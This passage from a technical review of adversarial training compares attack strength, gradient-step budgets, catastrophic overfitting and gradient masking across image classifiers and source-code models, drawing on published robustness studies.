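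Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, trace this to the use of one loss for both attack and defence. Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the error, which counts 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The defender can limit the error by lowering this bound, but an attacker who raises it may not cause any more mistakes. They instead have the attacker maximise the margin $f_j(x')-f_y(x')$, the score for a wrong class $j$ minus the score for the correct one, for each wrong class in turn, and keep the version of the input with the largest margin. If any allowed version fools the model, an exact search for the largest margin will find one. The defender still minimises cross-entropy on the result, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

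The claim that the usual use of cross-entropy "voids all guarantees" on robustness goes too far if the search is exact. If the highest loss over all versions of an input is below $\ln 2$, about 0.69, the correct class always has more than half the probability, so no version can fool the model. The guarantee fails when the search is inexact or when the highest loss is above that level, as in the example.

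With this method, called BETA (for "best targeted attack"), Robey and colleagues reached about the same robustness as standard adversarial training. BETA also avoided robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test pictures falls as training continues. When used to test finished models, it matched and sometimes beat the best existing attacks. Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), which includes this work, compares 30 steps of BETA from one start with AutoAttack at 100 steps and five restarts.

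Mianjy and Arora also change the attacker's goal in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*. Their attack maximises a lower bound on the error instead of an upper bound, and they prove that PGD converges on this lower bound for two-layer networks.

BETA takes a lot of compute as a training attack because it runs a separate search for every wrong class, which means nine searches per picture on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet. Random search doesn't need a separate search for each class. Worst-of-10 already computes the scores for all classes on all ten versions, so with almost no extra compute, a defender could keep the version with the largest margin instead of the one with the highest loss.

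## How many gradient steps to spend on pixel perturbations

PGD gets stuck on rotations, but for pixel perturbations it is close to the strongest attack known. Uesato and colleagues tested this by running SPSA, which estimates slopes by trying out changes instead of using the model's gradients, on a CIFAR-10 model they had trained with PGD at $\varepsilon = 8$. The model's accuracy was 51% under SPSA and 47% under PGD, and SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of the pictures. A defender against pixel perturbations can therefore usually train on PGD, and the main remaining decision is the number of steps, $K$. By the earlier count of passes, training with $K$ steps takes about $K+1$ times as much compute as ordinary training.

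### What each extra step adds

In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained a Wide ResNet with 28 layers and 36 million weights on CIFAR-10, using PGD with between 1 and 16 steps. They tested every model with a much stronger combination of attacks, including 100-step PGD variants from five starting points and a 200-step attack from ten. In the last column, the training data also include 500,000 web images that a separate classifier labelled. Accuracies are in percent.

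| Steps $K$ | Relative compute | Unaltered | Robust | Robust, extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 70.31 | 33.48 | 41.79 |
| 2 | 3 | 87.84 | 47.75 | 53.93 |
| 4 | 5 | 87.98 | 47.91 | 55.49 |
| 8 | 9 | 86.32 | 50.05 | 57.93 |
| 10 | 11 | 84.85 | 50.80 | 58.41 |
| 16 | 17 | 85.90 | 51.31 | 58.87 |

Going from 4 steps to 8 adds 2.59 points according to the paper's text, but the figures in its table differ by only 2.14. Going from 8 to 10 adds 0.75 points, and going from 10 to 16 adds 0.51, so the returns shrink quickly whichever figure is right. Two steps give 93% of the robust accuracy of sixteen steps for less than a fifth of the compute.

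The smallest differences may be noise. Ten training runs with $K=10$ varied by about 0.23 points, and the gain from 10 steps to 16 is only about twice that. The rows other than $K=10$ also seem to come from the better of two runs, which slightly favours them. The step size changes with $K$ too, because Gowal and colleagues use larger steps when there are fewer of them. With $K=1$ the step size is 10, which is larger than $\varepsilon$.

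Returns from extra steps shrink more slowly on handwritten digits. *Amata* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2020) reports robust accuracy on MNIST of 68.07% after training with 10 steps, 85.23% with 20 and 90.56% with 40. The usual $\varepsilon$ for digits is about ten times as large as for CIFAR-10, which may be why training with few steps gives much lower robust accuracy.

Training with a wider perturbation range also makes the attack stronger, without adding passes. When Gowal and colleagues trained with $\varepsilon = 9.6$ and tested with $\varepsilon = 8$, ten-step training reached 51.81%, half a point more than sixteen steps gave. With the additional pictures, the wider range helped less, and sixteen steps scored 0.1 points higher.

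### Training on one step

The original form of FGSM training, which starts each attack from the unaltered image, tends to produce masked gradients. In *Fast is better than free* (2020), Wong, Rice and Kolter made single-step training workable by starting from a random point within the allowed range. They also shortened training by using half-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls.

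*Gradient-Guided Dynamic Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared this single-step method with seven-step PGD on CIFAR-10. In short runs of about ten epochs, single-step training took 5.6 minutes and gave 43.86% accuracy under a 100-step attack, while seven-step training took 15.1 minutes and gave 43.17%. In 50-epoch runs, seven-step training was more accurate, with 49.03% against 45.77%. It took 159 minutes instead of 40, almost exactly the factor of four expected from the number of forward-backward passes.

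The extra steps helped only in the longer training run. Seven-step training probably had too little time in the shorter run, since its model classified just 70.90% of unaltered pictures correctly. A defender with a few minutes of compute is better off taking one step, but a defender with a few hours can gain about three points by taking more steps.

### How catastrophic overfitting develops

Single-step training can also fail through catastrophic overfitting. The model's accuracy under PGD climbs for many passes through the data and then suddenly drops, sometimes to zero, while the model still resists the single-step attack. Wong and colleagues found that this occurs when the step size exceeds 10. Wang, Zhang and colleagues reproduced it with a step size of 12 and a constant learning rate, and accuracy collapsed on the 23rd pass.

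A made-up example shows how training can cause this. Draw a straight line from the original picture to the one that a single step returns, and let $s$ run from 0 to 1 along it. Early in training the loss rises steadily along the line, so learning the correct label at $s=1$ lowers the loss everywhere on it. But training only ever uses the far end. A flexible network can keep the loss low there and let it rise in between, for example as

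$$\ell(s) = 0.2 + 4h\,s(1-s).$$

The loss is 0.2 at both ends and $0.2+h$ in the middle. At $s=0$ the slope is $4h$, so the gradient points towards the middle, but a full-length step goes past it to the other end, where the loss is again 0.2. The training loss therefore stays at 0.2 whatever the value of $h$, and training does not push $h$ down. An attack with several shorter steps stops near the middle. If there are only two classes, this attack causes a misclassification once $h$ exceeds 0.49, because the loss there is then above $\ln 2$.

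In this example a higher hump also means a steeper slope, which fits a measurement by Wang, Zhang and colleagues. They summed the sizes of the loss gradients with respect to the input over the whole training set, and the total surged in the same pass in which robustness collapsed. The example doesn't explain why the collapse is so abrupt. The change may reinforce itself, since a single-step attack that overshoots produces easy pictures, and training on them does little to restore robustness.

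The random start helps because it leaves some pixels short of the limit. Suppose $\varepsilon = 8$ and raising a pixel's value increases the loss. The start sets the pixel's change between $-8$ and 8, the step adds 10, and the projection clips the result at 8. The pixel ends at the limit if it started at $-2$ or above, which happens 62.5% of the time, and otherwise it ends between 2 and 8. With a step of 12, the share at the limit rises to 75%, and with a step of 16 it reaches 100%. Large steps therefore undo the effect of the random start, and the model again trains only on perturbations at the limit.

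### Stopping the collapse, or preventing it

Wong and colleagues set aside a batch of training images, attack it with five-step PGD during training, and stop when the model loses its robustness. Wang, Zhang and colleagues track the total gradient size, which the attack has to compute anyway, and stop when its growth suddenly speeds up. Over five runs with a step size of 12, accuracy under the 100-step attack was 40.47% with the PGD check and 41.80% with the gradient check. This difference is smaller than the 2.4-point variation between runs with the PGD check, but the gradient check gave more consistent results and stopped the runs about four passes earlier.

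Both checks preserve only what the model learned before the collapse, so the defender still loses the rest of the planned run. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried to prevent the collapse by penalising the model when its gradient at the original picture points in a different direction from its gradient at a random nearby point. In the example above, the slope changes sign halfway along the line, so this penalty would discourage the hump from forming. The penalty requires additional backward passes, which use up part of the compute the defender saved by taking only one step.

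A defender can spend that compute on a second attack step instead. In an experiment by Gowal and colleagues, a second step raised robust accuracy from 33.48% to 47.75%. Their single-step run, which used a random start and a step size of 10 for 200 passes through the data, probably collapsed. They saved the version of each model that did best against a 40-step attack, so the 33.48% most likely comes from early in training.

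Training with two gradient steps doesn't reliably produce a robust model. Ye and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model this way, and its accuracy was only 31.70% under 20-step PGD and 13.36% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, another gradient method. Gowal and colleagues warn that training with fewer than seven steps often masks gradients unless the defender takes special care.

### Defences that only looked strong

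A tester who used only the single-step attack would report that a model was robust even after catastrophic overfitting. Uesato and colleagues showed in 2018 that several published defences had scored well because of similarly weak tests. For each defence, they reran an evaluation like the original and then tried a more suitable attack.

| Defence | Data and $\varepsilon$ | Accuracy, original type of test | Accuracy, stronger test |
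|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8 | 75% | 10% |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2 | 15% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2 | 36% | 1% |
| High-level guided denoiser | ImageNet, 2 | 75% | 0% |

The denoiser is a network that cleans the picture before the classifier sees it. It had won a competition against more than 100 attacks, none of which had access to the defended model. The original evaluation also built its adversarial pictures against the classifier alone and then passed them through the denoiser. Uesato and colleagues ran ordinary PGD on the denoiser and classifier together, using gradients nobody had computed before, and accuracy fell to zero.

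Random resizing and padding, which gives the attacker a slightly different model each time, came second in the same competition. The original evaluation used a fixed set of 21 padding patterns. Uesato and colleagues instead drew a new pattern at every step, so the attack followed the average gradient over all the patterns.

The remaining two defences do block gradients. JPEG compression includes rounding, which has no useful slope. PixelDefend adjusts the picture through a long series of optimisation steps to make it more typical of the training data, and the gradient shrinks almost to nothing on its way back through them. For these defences Uesato and colleagues used SPSA. It draws a vector $v$ that contains a random $+1$ or $-1$ for each pixel value, moves the picture a distance $\delta$ along $v$ in both directions, and estimates the gradient of the attacker's objective $J$ as

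$$\hat g = \frac{J(x+\delta v) - J(x-\delta v)}{2\delta}\,v.$$

The attack averages this estimate over many draws before each step. Since $\delta$ isn't infinitesimal, SPSA measures how $J$ changes over a distance, so a rounding step or a small flat spot doesn't stop it. However, it is orders of magnitude less efficient than a gradient attack, which rules it out for training. Even testing PixelDefend with it took a lot of compute, and a longer search might have pushed accuracy below 10%.

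Gradient masking can appear even without a component that blocks gradients. Gowal and colleagues changed only the quantity that PGD maximises during training, from the cross-entropy loss to the margin. The resulting model was slightly more accurate than the usual one under a 40-step attack on the margin (54.72% against 53.87%), but less accurate under the full set of attacks (48.79% against 50.80%). With the extra training images, its accuracy fell by more than six points from the first test to the second.

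This complicates the case for attacking the margin instead of the loss, at least when the attack uses gradients. Gowal and colleagues found a larger gap with MART, a training method that gives more weight to images the model gets wrong. One large MART model had 71.08% accuracy under 20-step PGD but 60.63% under the stronger attacks.

Some newer defences mask gradients by design, and their developers try to correct for this. The defence in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) classifies a picture by its distance to typical examples of each class. For each batch, it recomputes some of those examples from the model's own predictions. A tiny change to the picture can flip a prediction and shift the examples abruptly, so standard gradient attacks would overstate robustness. Wang therefore attacks several smoother stand-ins for the model, including the original underlying classifier,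 and looks for the worst result.

### Fewer steps early, more steps later

Methods that ration attack steps need the same scrutiny, because their developers have mostly tested them with PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack.

Amata, Ye and colleagues' method, increases the number of attack steps linearly from $K_{\min}$ to $K_{\max}$ during training. It shortens each step in proportion, so the total distance an attack can travel stays the same. On CIFAR-10, the number of steps rises from 2 to 10, with an average of six. This should take about 64% of the compute of ten-step training, and the measured time was 62%.

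| CIFAR-10 training method | 20-step PGD | Carlini–Wagner | Time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 2 steps | 31.70% | 13.36% | 1.9 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 47.31% | 51.73% | 6.4 |
| Amata, 2 to 10 steps | 47.62% | 52.94% | 4.0 |
| Friendly adversarial training | 41.34% | 41.16% | 4.1 |
| Convergence-based schedule | 47.75% | 47.70% | 7.3 |

The last row shows the method that loosens the attack's convergence limit early in training. It matched ten-step PGD under the PGD test but saved no time. Friendly adversarial training, which stops the attack soon after the first error, took about as long as Amata and was six points less robust. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also found that it lost about three and a half points against seven-step PGD, so whether it is as competitive as its developers claim seems to depend on the setting.

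The abstract of *Amata* claims similar robustness in a third to a half of the time, but these full runs show smaller savings. The larger savings come from measuring how long each method takes to reach a fixed error rate under attack. On CIFAR-10, Amata took 44% as long as ten-step PGD to bring that rate below 55%.

A fairer comparison would be with a constant six steps, which takes the same compute as Amata, but Ye and colleagues don't report that run on CIFAR-10. Judging by the step counts that Gowal and colleagues tried, six steps might score one or two points lower than ten, so the schedule itself can't add much more than that. The MNIST results support the schedule better. There, Amata used 5 to 40 steps, averaging about 22, and reached 91.47%, whereas a constant 20 steps reached 85.23% in slightly less time. Using more of the steps late in training evidently helped in that case.

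Ye and colleagues explain the benefit with a loss that has one weight $\theta$ and one input $x$:

$$\ell(\theta,x) = \frac{\theta^2}{2} - \frac{(x-\theta)^2}{\theta^2+1}.$$

The worst-case loss is $\theta^2/2$, so training drives $\theta$ towards zero. As $\theta$ shrinks, the loss curves more sharply in $x$, and a gradient attack needs shorter steps to settle at the maximum. Starting from $\theta = 2$, the curvature and the best number of steps both grow by a factor of five. However, this function was chosen to have that property, and the claim that real networks behave similarly is based on plots of the loss around a picture at two points in training. März's gradient measurements are evidence against that claim. The schedule seems to work, but it is still unclear why.

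Wang, Zhang and colleagues use gradient size to decide when to add attack steps. After each pass through the data, their method compares the total gradient size with a threshold it set earlier. If the total is higher, it adds one step and resets the threshold. They reason that a small gradient means the attacked picture is near a maximum of the loss. That holds for a maximum inside the allowed range, but at the edge, the loss can be as high as the range permits and still be rising steeply. Gradient size is therefore a rough guide to how well an attack has done.

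This rule cut the training time of ordinary seven-step PGD by only 9%, with accuracy practically unchanged at 49.12%. It cut MART's training time much more, from 148 minutes to 52, but accuracy under the 100-step attack fell from 54.23% to 48.98%.

Combining the rule with free adversarial training gave a better trade-off. Free adversarial training uses each backward pass to update both the weights and the pixel changes, then processes the same batch again, starting from the updated pixel changes. The combined method, M-DEAT, reached 47.81% in 100 minutes. It scored about a point lower than seven-step PGD but took 63% of the time, and it scored two points higher than single-step training but took two and a half times as long.

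At a much larger scale, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) introduces AdvXL, which splits training into a long phase with small images and a weak attack, and a short phase with full-size images and more attack steps. AdvXL raised the best robust accuracy on ImageNet by 11.4 points against perturbations that limit the change to each pixel. It also used a very large model and a web-scale dataset, so the result shows that this schedule is compatible with high robustness, but not how much the schedule contributed.

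### Recomputing only part of the network

Successive PGD steps change the image only slightly, so much of the computation in one step nearly repeats the last. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (Hou, Gao and Liu, 2025) proposes Spiking-PGD, an attack that compares each layer's input with its input at the previous step and reuses the layer's old output if the relative change is below a threshold $\rho$.

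Reusing a stored output would normally cut off the gradient, because the output no longer depends on the current input. So Spiking-PGD carries the gradient back through the layer as if the layer had just computed the output. Hou and colleagues find that, on three image datasets, Spiking-PGD is a stronger attack than PGD with fewer steps and the same total compute. The difference is clearest when compute is scarce.

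For adversarial training, they start with $\rho = 0.1$ and lower it to zero over 200 passes through the data, so the attack becomes more exact during training. They report nearly the same best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 as with ordinary PGD, for under 30% of the computation. The evidence is a set of training curves, and the 30% figure is measured in operations, not running time. Skipped layers also need a backward calculation. If the saving applies only to forward passes, and forward and backward passes take equal compute, an attack reported at 30% would take about 65% as much compute as ordinary PGD.

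Hou and colleagues don't discuss another consequence of the published rule. If the first layer reuses its output, the second layer's input doesn't change, so the second layer and every layer after it also reuse their outputs. In their measurements on an ordinary ResNet-18, the first layer's relative change between steps was at most 1.2%. The threshold falls that low only after about 143 of the 200 passes. Until then, an attack that followed the rule literally would compute one gradient and keep moving the pixels in the same direction, which amounts to a single long step.

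If the code works this way, Spiking-PGD is mostly single-step training followed by a shorter phase with more steps. That would fit the sharp drop in robust accuracy between passes 25 and 50, and the recovery once the threshold had fallen. The paper attributes the drop to frequent reuse of outputs and doesn't mention catastrophic overfitting. A run with one step for the first 143 passes and ten steps afterwards would test this directly, without Spiking-PGD's extra machinery.

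### Steps, parameters or data

A defender who can already run ten steps has other uses for additional compute. The table compares some that Gowal and colleagues tried, starting from the 28-layer network trained with ten steps, which reached 50.80% robust accuracy. The compute figures are relative to that run and come from the number of passes for the attack steps and from their approximate training times for the larger networks and extra images.

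| Change | Relative compute | Gain in robust accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 steps instead of 10 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Twice the width | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| 46 layers and 1.5 times the width | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| 500,000 extra pictures | 1.3 | 7.6 |
| Averaging the weights over training | about 1 | 1.5 |

Each doubling of compute adds about 0.8 points when used for more gradient steps, 0.6 for a wider network and 1.1 for a deeper one. Given the noise in these figures, more steps and a larger model help about equally for the same compute, and the choice between a wider and a deeper network matters as much as the choice between more steps and a larger model.

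Extra data help far more than either, as long as they resemble the original pictures. Gowal and colleagues ranked web pictures by how confidently a classifier assigned them to one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Going from the best 200,000 to the best 500,000 added 1.8 points, but going from there to a million lost 0.2. Training for longer doesn't help. Without extra data, doubling the passes from 200 to 400 lowered robust accuracy by 0.64 points, because the model began to overfit the training pictures.

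Gowal and colleagues reached 65.88% by combining a larger network with extra data, averaged weights, a smoother activation function and a consistency penalty. That is 15 points above the starting point, apparently with no additional attack steps.

Bartoldson and colleagues studied the balance between model size and data more systematically in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They fitted formulas that predict robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the size of the model and the amount and quality of synthetic training pictures. Earlier record-holding models had used more compute than their robustness required, and Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% under AutoAttack by balancing model size and data better. The formulas predict a ceiling near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would also classify only about 90% of the attacked pictures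 correctly, because some no longer show their original class.

These formulas cover model size and data, so they don't directly show when another attack step is the better use of compute. The step counts above suggest that on CIFAR-10, using more than about ten steps is rarely worth the extra compute.

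## Training on one transformation and facing several

An attacker who can change an input in several ways can also combine them. This is easy with computer programs, because many edits don't change a program's behaviour and an attacker can apply one after another. In *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (2020), Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues trained models against an attacker who makes one edit and tested them against one who makes five.

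### The attacker who edits programs

The models read the body of a method (a named block of code) and predict its name. In one example, a model called code2seq correctly predicts the name "indexOfTarget", but predicts "search" after someone adds statements that print log messages. The F1 score, here from 0 to 100, measures how well the words in the predicted name match those in the real one. Missing words and extra words both lower it.

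The attacker has eight kinds of edit. Three of them rename a local variable, a parameter or a field. The others add a statement that never runs (dead code), add a print statement, wrap the method in an error handler that passes every error on, replace "true" or "false" with an equivalent comparison, or unroll one pass of a while loop. A $k$-edit attacker applies $k$ edits in a row and looks for the result with the highest loss:

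$$\max_{q \in \mathcal{Q}^k} L(\theta, q(x), y).$$

Here $x$ is the program, $y$ is its correct name, and $\mathcal{Q}^k$ contains every sequence of $k$ edits with every choice of words for them.

Counting only the kinds of edit, there are 8 sequences for $k=1$ and $8^5 = 32{,}768$ for $k=5$. Every edit except the loop edit also needs a word, such as a new variable name, from the models' vocabulary of 15,000 words. Each sequence of five such edits therefore allows about $7.6\times10^{20}$ combinations of words.

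The attack enumerates the edits but uses a gradient to choose the words:

1. Take each possible sequence of $k$ edits in turn.
2. Apply it to the program, leaving a hole wherever an edit needs a word. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call the result a sketch.
3. Fill the holes with the words that the gradient suggests.
4. Keep the completed program if its loss is the highest so far.

For the third step, the network represents each word as a list of 15,000 numbers, with a 1 at that word's position and 0 everywhere else. One backward pass gives the slope of the loss with respect to every number. The attack takes one step up the slope and fills the hole with the word whose number is now largest. Like FGSM, this treats the loss as a straight-line function of the input, so the chosen word may not be the one that raises the loss most. If a renamed variable occurs several times, the attack averages the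 slopes over its occurrences.

### Fitting the attack into training

The edits work on a program's syntax tree, but the network takes as input a list of words or a sample of paths through the tree. Editing programs during training would mean calling an outside tool and converting between the two formats at every step. Ramakrishnan and colleagues avoid this by preparing all the sketches before training and only filling in the holes during it.

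They save more compute by choosing new words only once per pass through the data, or once every two passes for code2seq. They also apply the same kind of edit to a whole batch, choosing the one that gives the highest loss over the batch. If adding a print statement raises the loss most on average, every program in the batch gets one, even those for which renaming a parameter would have raised the loss more.

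By the earlier count of passes with $b=1$, this takes about 14 times as much compute as ordinary training when the words change on every pass. The figure covers filling eight sketches, comparing their losses, and training on both the original and the edited program. Searching all 32,768 five-edit sequences the same way would take about 49,000 times as much compute as ordinary training.

### One-edit training against five edits

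The table gives F1 scores on CodeSearchNet's Java methods, one of the study's four datasets. The seq2seq model reads a program as a sequence of word parts, and code2seq samples paths through the syntax tree. "Augmented" models trained on the original programs and one randomly edited copy of each. For "worst edit, random words", the training attack chose among the eight edits but filled in the words at random. Both test attacks use the gradient to choose words.

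| Model | Training | Relative compute | Unattacked | One edit | Five edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seq2seq | Standard | 1 | 32.3 | 17.2 | 9.8 |
| seq2seq | Augmented | 2 | 32.6 | 21.4 | 15.6 |
| seq2seq | Worst edit, random words | 6 | 38.1 | 30.1 | 25.1 |
| seq2seq | Worst edit, gradient words | 14 | 37.8 | 32.8 | 29.7 |
| code2seq | Standard | 1 | 39.2 | 19.6 | 12.1 |
| code2seq | Augmented | 2 | 39.4 | 19.7 | 11.8 |
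| code2seq | Worst edit, random words | 6 | 40.0 | 23.5 | 17.6 |
| code2seq | Worst edit, gradient words | 10 | 40.6 | 27.5 | 22.0 |

One-edit training with gradient words triples seq2seq's score under five edits, from 9.8 to 29.7. On the other three datasets, seq2seq scores between 26.3 and 33.4 under five edits with this training, and between 10.4 and 16.5 with standard training.

The gain for code2seq is smaller, and five edits still cut its score nearly in half. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest that code2seq is harder to protect because a single edit can change several of the paths it samples.

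Choosing the words by gradient adds 3.0 to 5.3 points over random words under the five-edit attack, across both models and all four datasets. This gain would hardly show in a test that filled the holes at random. Under one edit with random words, the two seq2seq models in the table score 34.0 and 34.3.

One-edit training plausibly carries over to longer sequences because the training and the test use the same eight kinds of edit. Each edit leaves at most one hole for the attacker to fill, so a five-edit program contains at most five hostile words, mostly in the kinds of places where such words appeared during training. The result therefore doesn't show what happens when an attacker uses a kind of edit outside those eight. Ramakrishnan and colleagues also limit their claim to training with $k=1$ and testing with $k=5$. They didn't train with larger $k$, so we don't know how much robustness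 a defender loses by training with one edit.

### Ten sequences out of 32,768

The five-edit attacker in these tests is much weaker than the one defined, because Ramakrishnan and colleagues drew only ten sequences at random and kept the worst result for each program. With code2seq, preparing, filling and testing ten versions of 20,000 programs took 190 minutes, so testing all 32,768 sequences would take more than 400 days. A tester can usually run the full grid of rotations and shifts even when the defender lacks the compute to train on it, but the full search over edit sequences takes too long for both.

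When they drew more sequences to attack the seq2seq model trained with gradient words, its F1 score fell from 29.7 with ten sequences to 28.5 with twenty, 27.6 with forty and 27.4 with fifty. They conclude that the attack "saturates very quickly", which seems too optimistic. The first doubling lowered the score by 1.2 points and the second by 0.9, and going from 40 sequences to 32,768 takes nearly ten more doublings. If each doubling had three quarters of the effect of the one before, the full search would lower the score to about 25. The models with standard training would presumably lose further points too, so one-edit training would probably keep much of its advantage.

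Ten random sequences of edits can easily miss the most harmful combinations. Dead code, print statements and error handlers are among the most effective single edits, but a random sequence of five edits includes all three less than 8% of the time. Ten sequences have a 56% chance of including at least one with all three, and fifty have a 98% chance.

### Newer code models

Recent code models still have this weakness. *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations* (2026) tests four models that compare or classify programs and finds that all four get worse when someone rewrites a program without changing its behaviour. Training on such rewrites makes the models more robust and preserves or improves their ordinary performance.

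*Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) finds that most models for detecting security flaws perform worse after meaning-preserving edits to the code, but UniXCoder loses only 0.1% on average. The paper attributes this to contrastive learning during pretraining, which teaches a model to give matching inputs similar internal representations. Contrastive learning resembles the invariance penalties that worked well for rotations.

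Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026), in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, use a stricter measure, counting a detected flaw as safe only if the model still detects it under each of five edit variants. For five of the six language models they tested, at most 13% of the detected flaws meet this standard. Testing more kinds of edit could lower that share but not raise it.

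A defender can also train directly on sequences of edits. *Attack logics, not outputs* (2026) does this for a 0.8-billion-parameter language model that classifies code. The method applies random sequences of one to four edits from a list of eight, which allows 4,680 sequences, and keeps the edited programs that change the model's answer. This needs no gradients and happens before fine-tuning, so it takes little compute. But the edited programs may go out of date during fine-tuning, as stored rotations do.

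The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes adversarial training on transformed code as the primary defence, but warns that it may not generalise to new attack strategies and may make a model worse on ordinary code. Testing the model alone may also not be enough. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) finds that the ranking of models by robustness can change when the same models run inside a different agent, the software that lets a model carry out a task in several steps.

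### Pictures under several changes at once

*Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) combines changes to an image's hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation with a perturbation of individual pixels. The attack makes these six changes one after another, running PGD on each. For rotation, for example, it adjusts only the angle, then applies the next change to the rotated image.

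The order matters because each change acts on the result of the previous one, and six changes can be ordered in 720 ways. Hsiung and colleagues also use gradients to search for a good order. They replace the fixed order with a table of weights that sets how strongly each change counts at each position, adjust the weights to raise the loss, and then convert the table to the nearest definite order.

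The table shows accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-50, with an attack that searches for the order.

| Training | Unaltered | Five changes | Five changes and pixel perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2 | 44.2 | 0.0 |
| Pixel perturbations only | 87.0 | 21.3 | 3.7 |
| All six, random order | 82.3 | 66.0 | 18.8 |
| All six, searched order | 82.1 | 66.6 | 21.8 |

Training on pixel perturbations alone cuts accuracy under the other five changes by more than half compared with standard training. Training against one family of changes can therefore make a model less robust to others. Training on all six helps a great deal, but accuracy under the full attack is still only 21.8%.

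With seven gradient steps for each of six changes, this training takes 43 times as much compute as ordinary training, by the earlier count. Searching for the order raises the training time from 16 hours to 28 on eight V100 graphics cards. The model gains three points under the full attack and almost nothing under the five changes without pixel perturbations. On a wider network, the search raises the time from 28 hours to 55, and the model gains 1.8 points under the full attack but loses 1.1 under the five changes. For most defenders, a random order is the better choice, and Hsiung and colleagues use one on ImageNet.

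Replacing the gradient search with random changes reduces robustness more. Hsiung and colleagues also applied random colour changes and rotations to the training pictures in advance, then ran ordinary adversarial training on pixel perturbations. On the wider network, the best of these models reached 47.5% accuracy under the five changes and 9.8% under the full attack, compared with 67.8% and 20.1% for the model trained using gradient search in a random order. Fixing the random changes before training probably made them weaker.

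### Why gradients beat the grid here

Hsiung and colleagues also compared their gradient attack with grid search, using all five changes in a fixed order. With five random starts and ten steps per change, the gradient attack found more errors with much less computation. This comparison differs in several ways from the one in which gradient attacks failed on rotations and shifts, which may explain why the results seem to conflict.

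The grid is much coarser in the new comparison because its size grows exponentially with the number of changes. Five starts, ten steps and five changes make 250 gradient steps, or 500 passes with $b=1$. A grid with three values per change has 243 points, and one with four has 1,024. The same compute therefore allows only three or four angles, while the grid that Engstrom and colleagues used for rotations and shifts has 31. Even ten values per change would need 100,000 points and leave gaps of more than 2° between angles.

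The rotations are also smaller, at most 10° in either direction, and the attack includes no shifts. Colour changes are probably easier to optimise with gradients, because they change each pixel's value without moving the pixel.

The attack's settings also help. Each step changes the angle by at least 2.5°, so ten steps from five random starts can test up to 50 angles within a range of only 20°. The attack stops as soon as it finds an error. When Hsiung and colleagues turned off this early stopping, the success rate fell by about 2%, presumably because some searches passed through an error and moved on to a harmless setting. For rotation, the attack therefore works partly like a random search, which does well on rotations. Hsiung and colleagues didn't compare gradients with a grid on rotation alone, so we can't tell how much each difference contributes.

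Gradient attacks also work on spatial changes that have many parameters. In *Joint Adversarial Training*, Zhang and Wang (2019) let the attacker move each pixel separately by up to 0.3 pixels. For a 32-by-32-pixel picture, the attack then has 2,048 parameters instead of three. Their gradient attack lowered a standard CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 95.6% to 0.1%. This supports Engstrom and colleagues' suspicion that gradient attacks fail on rotations and shifts because there are so few parameters to adjust.

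### The price of covering several families

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, measured how much accuracy a defender gives up by training against both pixel perturbations with $\varepsilon = 4$ and the usual rotations and shifts. The defender runs both attacks on each picture, then trains either on both results or only on the one with the higher loss. In the last column of the table, the attacker uses the more harmful of the two attacks on each picture. All figures are percent accuracy on CIFAR-10.

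| Trained on | Unaltered | Pixel perturbations | Rotations and shifts | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel perturbations | 92.0 | 71.0 | 8.9 | 8.7 |
| Rotations and shifts | 94.9 | 0.0 | 82.5 | 0.0 |
| Both results | 93.6 | 67.8 | 78.2 | 65.2 |
| Higher loss only | 93.1 | 69.6 | 75.2 | 65.7 |

Without a trade-off, one model could match both specialised models and reach 71.0% in the last column, but the best result is 5.3 points lower. The tests used 1,000 pictures, so the half-point difference between the two ways of combining the attacks is well within sampling error. Training compute grows in proportion to the number of families because the defender runs a separate attack for each.

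Tramèr and Boneh prove that a trade-off is unavoidable in a simple artificial problem. One pixel is a strong clue to the class, and many others are weak clues that are reliable only together. Small pixel perturbations can reverse all the weak clues but not the strong one, so a classifier that resists them has to rely on the strong pixel. Shifting the picture hides that pixel among $N$ possible positions, where $N$ is 49 for shifts of up to 3 pixels, so a classifier that resists shifts has to ignore those positions and rely on the weak clues. Any classifier's average error over the two attacks is at least $1/2 - O(1/\sqrt{N})$, which for large $N$ is close to guessing between two classes.

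Tramèr and Boneh point out that, for real pictures, a system could look for the black areas that a rotation or shift leaves, and use the rotation-trained model when it finds them and the pixel-trained model otherwise. Its average accuracy over the two attacks would be about 77%, compared with 73% for the best jointly trained model. So part of the loss in average accuracy comes from adversarial training, which did not produce this solution. An attacker who combined both changes in one picture could still defeat the system.

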